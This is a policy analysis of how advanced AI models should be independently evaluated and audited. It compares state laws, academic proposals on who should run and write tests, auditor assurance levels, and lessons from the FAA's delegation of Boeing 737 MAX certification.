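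An earlier version of SB 813 would have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks on compliance with state law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law omits the advanced standard. The agency must instead consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers would benefit from standards that are easy to meet.

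Kalkar and colleagues suggest requiring only the checks that verifiers can already do reliably, and adding others as the methods improve. Waiting for perfect standards would leave companies to judge themselves in the meantime. An IVO would have to disclose when no reliable method exists. It could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

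Licences could also specify how much confidence an audit provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A simple pass in Illinois would therefore provide less assurance than many readers might assume.

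### Who can afford it?

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had told legislators that audits are costly. A fixed cost hurts small companies most. Illinois deals with this by exempting developers with $500 million or less in revenue. A levy based on revenue would help smaller companies that still need an assessment.

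Registration fees may be harder on small verifiers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees from 100 registered auditors had to cover the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a group of three researchers might not be able to. The final law also exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions. California could protect small verifiers by paying part of the cost from general taxes or by basing fees on an auditor's income.

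### Legal protection for companies and verifiers

A voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join, and SB 813 originally offered them protection in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

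This would have made a certificate valuable whether or not the model was safe. Companies would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as banks that arranged CDOs wanted AAA ratings because investors needed them. Supporters could argue that a strict certifier would still make models safer and that injured people could still win with good evidence, but the company would have most of that evidence.

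The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is a better rule because a thorough audit can still help a careful company, and an injured person can show that a poor audit proves little. But it gives companies less reason to volunteer for an assessment unless customers or insurers ask for one. Companies that pass Connecticut's pilot can also use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

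The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would instead protect the verifiers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, nobody could sue an IVO except for wilful misconduct. Without that protection, a small non-profit might refuse to assess a powerful model because one honest mistake could bankrupt it. But it would also cover careless verifiers. Limiting damages or requiring verifiers to carry insurance would protect honest ones while still penalising carelessness.

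### Public support

Polls find strong support for outside checks on AI companies, but some of the evidence comes from an interested party. In Fathom's 2025 survey, most Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, and 70% considered them "an important first step", as Kalkar and colleagues report. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Its figures may be accurate, but most respondents had probably never heard of an IVO, so their answers may have depended heavily on how the survey described one.

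A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which has no such connection to Fathom, found that 86% of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. This is good evidence that people want compulsory standards, which SB 813 does not impose. It is weaker evidence that they want private verifiers, because a government regulator could also enforce independent standards.

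## Rules proposed for deciding who evaluates what

California will approve private verifiers and Illinois will require audits, but neither state's law assigns evaluations to the evaluators best placed to do them. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon could go to the same firm as a coding test that anyone can download. Researchers have proposed rules for assigning evaluations, and the most detailed comes from a comparison of older industries.

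### What nine systems of oversight have in common

Stein and colleagues compared nine systems of oversight. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. They scored each system on seven features, using a rough measurement for each:

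| Feature | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the international technical standards and the share still in development |
| Harm to outsiders | Rating of a related accident in Britain's National Risk Register |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years |
| Market concentration | An index that rises when a few firms hold most of the market |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the checks are, from desk reviews to trials in real use |
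| Sensitivity of the information | How strictly the government restricts access to it |
| Rarity of the skills | Salary for a comparable private job |

An audit is critical, in their terms, when the risk is serious and uncertain, verification is expensive and the information is sensitive. They also ranked the nine systems by how much of the work public bodies do, including writing the rules, collecting evidence and judging it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a longer version of the same paper, gives each system's average score across the features, where 1 is low and 3 is high:

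| System | Average score | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 2.66 | 1 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | 4 |
| Defence contractor cybersecurity | 1.86 | 5 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 8 |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 9 |

Public bodies do more of the work in industries with higher scores, and ranking the industries by score gives almost the same order as ranking them by public involvement. Stein and colleagues explain this as a compromise between independence and efficiency. A public body can inspect a few nuclear plants closely, but there are far too many radio devices for it to test them all.

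Nine cases are too few to show that the features caused the arrangements, and some of the measurements are poor. The search for nuclear plant cybersecurity returned 43 million news results and the search for planes 11.8 million, though few people would guess that the public worries more about nuclear plant cybersecurity. For medical software, the related accident in the risk register involved dangerous goods. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary.

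A more serious limit is that they did not measure whether any of the systems work. Credit ratings got a low score for harm to outsiders, even though inflated ratings contributed to a worldwide financial crisis. If an industry's oversight was badly designed, a rule based on existing practice could copy the mistake.

### The three-step rule

Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into three steps:

1. Decide whether the evaluation is critical. If it is, a public body should do it or appoint someone independent. Companies may choose their own evaluators only when people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
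2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms are better suited to a large volume of work that needs no sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of evaluator that fits both answers.

A public coding benchmark is the easiest case, and the rule assigns it to private evaluators. Anyone can run the benchmark through a model's ordinary interface, other evaluators can repeat the test, and a wrong score does little direct harm. Companies also release many models, so there is a lot to test. Private evaluators still have to watch for models that trained on the questions, but so would a government tester. The assignment could change if the benchmark became a measure of hacking ability, because an underestimate would then be more dangerous.

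The rule assigns white-box testing of whether a model can help with biological weapons to a public body or specialists it appoints, with the company helping to gather evidence. A missed ability could contribute to many deaths, there is no settled test, and the results could themselves help an attacker. Testers also need the model's weights and rare knowledge of both biology and AI. Few companies build models this advanced, so the number of tests should be manageable.

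Security audits of AI companies are harder to assign. Stein and colleagues generally leave them to private firms under public oversight, because security auditing is an established profession with its own standards. But they make an exception for some audits that use sensitive information. That exception could cover security audits, since a report on how to steal a model's weights would be very useful to someone trying to steal them. Their examples also conflict, since public bodies do most of the work on nuclear cybersecurity but much less on power grids. One solution would be to split the audit. A private firm could check routine matters such as passwords and staff access, and cleared specialists appointed by the government could look for weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service might exploit.

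The rule gives clear answers at the extremes but is less helpful in between. It also doesn't determine how critical AI is overall. Stein and colleagues score advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, which ranges from just above credit ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity.

### Does a public body need hundreds of staff?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body overseeing advanced AI in a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff. They divided the number of regulators in each older industry by its revenue, then scaled the result to $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. Aviation has about 1,800 regulators for $63 billion in revenue, or 29 per billion dollars, which would mean roughly 720 for AI. The ratio for medical devices would give only 100 to 200.

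The aviation figure is probably too high. About 1,370 of those regulators are in a division of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that mostly supervises airlines, pilots and repair shops. Only about 450 oversee the design and manufacture of aircraft, the closest equivalent to testing AI models, and scaling that number gives about 180. Revenue is also a doubtful guide, as Stein and colleagues concede. If AI revenue grew tenfold while companies released the same number of models, the estimated number of testers needed would also grow tenfold.

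They also asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work each kind of evaluation takes. For the next one to three years, assuming the risks are critical, the experts estimated that running an automated benchmark would take one to three people a week, and a thorough attempt to draw out a dangerous ability would take 10 to 100 people a month. If six companies each released six models a year, and each model needed one such attempt, the work would require 30 to 300 full-time staff for a single type of risk.

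A public body that covers biology, chemistry and hacking could therefore plausibly need hundreds of staff, but that figure is not established. The British institute is already within that range, with more than 100 technical staff. The American centre could not pay for the upper end on its $10 million a year.

### Boeing's role in approving the 737 MAX

Aviation is a useful test of the rule because the FAA has for decades had powers that AI evaluators mostly lack. It can demand information, and airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it. But the law also lets the FAA delegate certification work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, a unit of employees paid by the company acted on the FAA's behalf.

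By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing engineers, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, as reported in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. These included the plans covering MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. A faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and the software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed all 346 people on board. The aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported.

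Stein and colleagues rank aviation second for public involvement, although they note that outsiders collect some of the evidence. That ranking fits the FAA's legal responsibilities better than it fits who did the work on the 737 MAX. Because there are only nine cases, moving aviation down the ranking would noticeably weaken the pattern.

AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general found the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It had the authority to request any document about MCAS and to refuse the certificate, but it did not know enough about the software to see that it should.

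Boeing shares the blame, since it admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. But a regulator has to expect that some companies will mislead it. A team that had run its own simulations of a sensor failure would have depended less on what Boeing said.

It is not enough for an evaluator to run the test itself if the company can influence it. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that when the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An AI company could similarly coach testers on which prompts to use.

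Delegation has a reasonable defence. The Senate Commerce Committee cites the FAA's figure that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, when the FAA delegated a great deal. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and a regulator would need a far larger staff to check every part itself. But a good record with familiar technology was weak evidence that delegation would catch a flaw in a new automatic system.

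### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work. Managers who pressure them can face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work that relies on those assumptions. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an MCAS failure faster than the crews of the two aircraft that crashed did.

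In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) published a second audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations, but the target dates for 13 of them ranged from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. The audit concluded that "much work remains", as quoted in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

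On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, according to DOT OIG (2024), which audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories after the accident. The accident shows that a regulator can tighten one kind of check, in this case design certification, while missing problems elsewhere in the same company. Because the fault lay in manufacturing, it is not evidence that the new certification rules had failed.

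The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing's staff issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. If the inspectors regularly found more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff found in theirs, Boeing's staff would probably be missing some. The comparison would be more reliable if Boeing did not know in advance which aircraft the FAA would inspect.

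The AI Office in Brussels could end up like the FAA. It has strong legal powers but relies mostly on companies' own evaluations, and if it rarely tests a model itself, its staff may lose the ability to tell a good company report from a bad one. The British institute has skilled testers but no legal right to access a model. The three-step rule includes checking whether a public body has the necessary skills or could build them. The 737 MAX case suggests repeating this check every few years, because a regulator can lose its skills while keeping its powers.

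### Who should write the tests

An evaluator does not have to write its own tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, consider four ways to get them written. A government institute can write a test alone, write it with contractors, or pay an outside group to do so, or an AI company can write it. The memo offers nine criteria for choosing between these. Those about the risk include:

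- the expertise it requires
- whether the test needs secret information
- how urgently someone needs the test
- how strongly the writer wants to prevent the harm

Those about the method include:

- how much access to the model the writer needs
- the cost
- technical skill
- how easily others can verify that the test works

Under the proposed criteria, the government first narrows the field to organisations that can write the test, then chooses among them by speed and independence. Being easy to verify can make up for a test writer's lack of independence. If officials could quickly detect a bad test, they could let an AI company write it and benefit from the company's knowledge. They should choose a writer without a conflict of interest if a bad test would go unnoticed for years.

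The criteria can assign different evaluators to different tests for the same danger. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that a government institute write a white-box test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this could require classified knowledge. To find out whether a model helps novices by explaining public information, they suggest experiments that compare people working with and without the model. They propose that governments pay several outside groups to design these experiments, and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify. They think much of the work on biological risks needs no security clearance.

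Another proposal is for governments to negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would then have less reason to please AI companies.

The criteria are not weighted, so two officials could apply them honestly and disagree. Urgency, for example, favours whoever can work fastest, which may be the AI company, but independence counts against the company. Thurnherr and colleagues say the framework is not detailed enough for officials to make every decision with it, and that governments should keep revisiting the criteria as risks and methods change.

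### Private auditors under a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, including firms and non-profits. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reason to keep many details secret and outsiders often could not interpret them. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion. They also doubt that governments alone can supply enough expertise or keep up with the technology. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to attack their computer systems, so this kind of access has precedents.

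A non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would oversee these auditors, using standards approved by the government, and could revoke their accreditation. Such a body could still miss problems, as the FAA missed the flaws in MCAS while overseeing other people's checks. If it reads only finished reports, it may not notice what the auditors failed to test.

Their four levels of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), differ in how much the auditor relies on the company:

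| Level | How the audit works | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | Best current practice and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and covers more of its systems and practices | Not yet feasible |
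| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, an AAL-1 audit of the 737 MAX would have relied heavily on Boeing's account of MCAS. Only an AAL-4 audit could have ruled out that Boeing was misleading the auditor. METR's work inside Anthropic, which began after Brundage and colleagues published their levels, looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

Each finding would also state the conditions under which it remains valid, and would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an audit of the first version of Mythos Preview would not cover the later version.

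A post on the forum LessWrong, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, objects that papers on AI auditing, including this one, often treat producing evidence and analysing it as the same job. The two jobs may require very different skills. Someone who is good at breaking into computer systems may have no particular talent for judging whether a company's whole safety case is sound. The post also says companies will probably produce most of the relevant facts themselves, and outsiders only a small share. Stein and colleagues already separate collecting evidence from judging it, so their rule could assign the two jobs to different organisations.

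Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, with outside evaluators as "the backbone" of the system. The government would decide which dangers need testing, and outside evaluators would write and run the tests. Officials would then interpret the results and warn those who need to prepare. AI companies would provide early access to their models under formal agreements. Scale argues that companies should not decide who has time to prepare for a dangerous model.

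Scale would profit from this system, since it sells evaluations. It says that systematic early access should be a requirement, but also that its plan needs no new legislation, and without a law a company could still refuse access.

### Where the proposals disagree

The proposals have more in common than the labels "public" and "private" suggest. All of them want someone other than the AI company to check dangerous models, with access that the public does not have. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, is even a co-author of the nine-industry study, the Oxford memo and the auditing paper, although the memo and the auditing paper both say that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The clearest differences concern the most dangerous tests:

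| | Stein and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | A public body or specialists it appoints | Private auditors, though governments may test too | Outside evaluators |
| Who judges the result | A public body or specialists it appoints | Private auditors | The government |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The public body | Companies may, on standard terms meant to stop them shopping for a lenient auditor | The government |

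Some of these differences depend on facts that nobody has established. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can find enough skilled people. It would help to test this by having public and private teams search the same models for planted skills, like those an examiner could use to check IVOs, with equal time and access. If the private teams kept finding more, that would support their doubt. Governments could also publish how long their technical posts stay vacant and how quickly staff leave.

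Stein and colleagues expect evaluators to be more lenient when companies choose them. The Gujarat experiment found this leniency among pollution auditors, but METR takes no cash from AI companies, so it may behave differently. To test this, regulators could assign some evaluators at random, let companies choose others, and compare their findings on the same models.

People also disagree about how much of the testing requires classified information. Officials with security clearances could review a sample of unclassified tests, count how often classified information would have changed the conclusion, and publish the count without revealing the information. If the count were low, there would be less reason to exclude private evaluators from weapons-related tests.

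Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. If private auditors proved better at finding dangerous abilities, some people would still want officials who answer to voters to make the judgement, because a mistake could kill people who never agreed to take the risk. Others would not trust a government, however good its testers were, because it might keep a model's hacking abilities for its own use.
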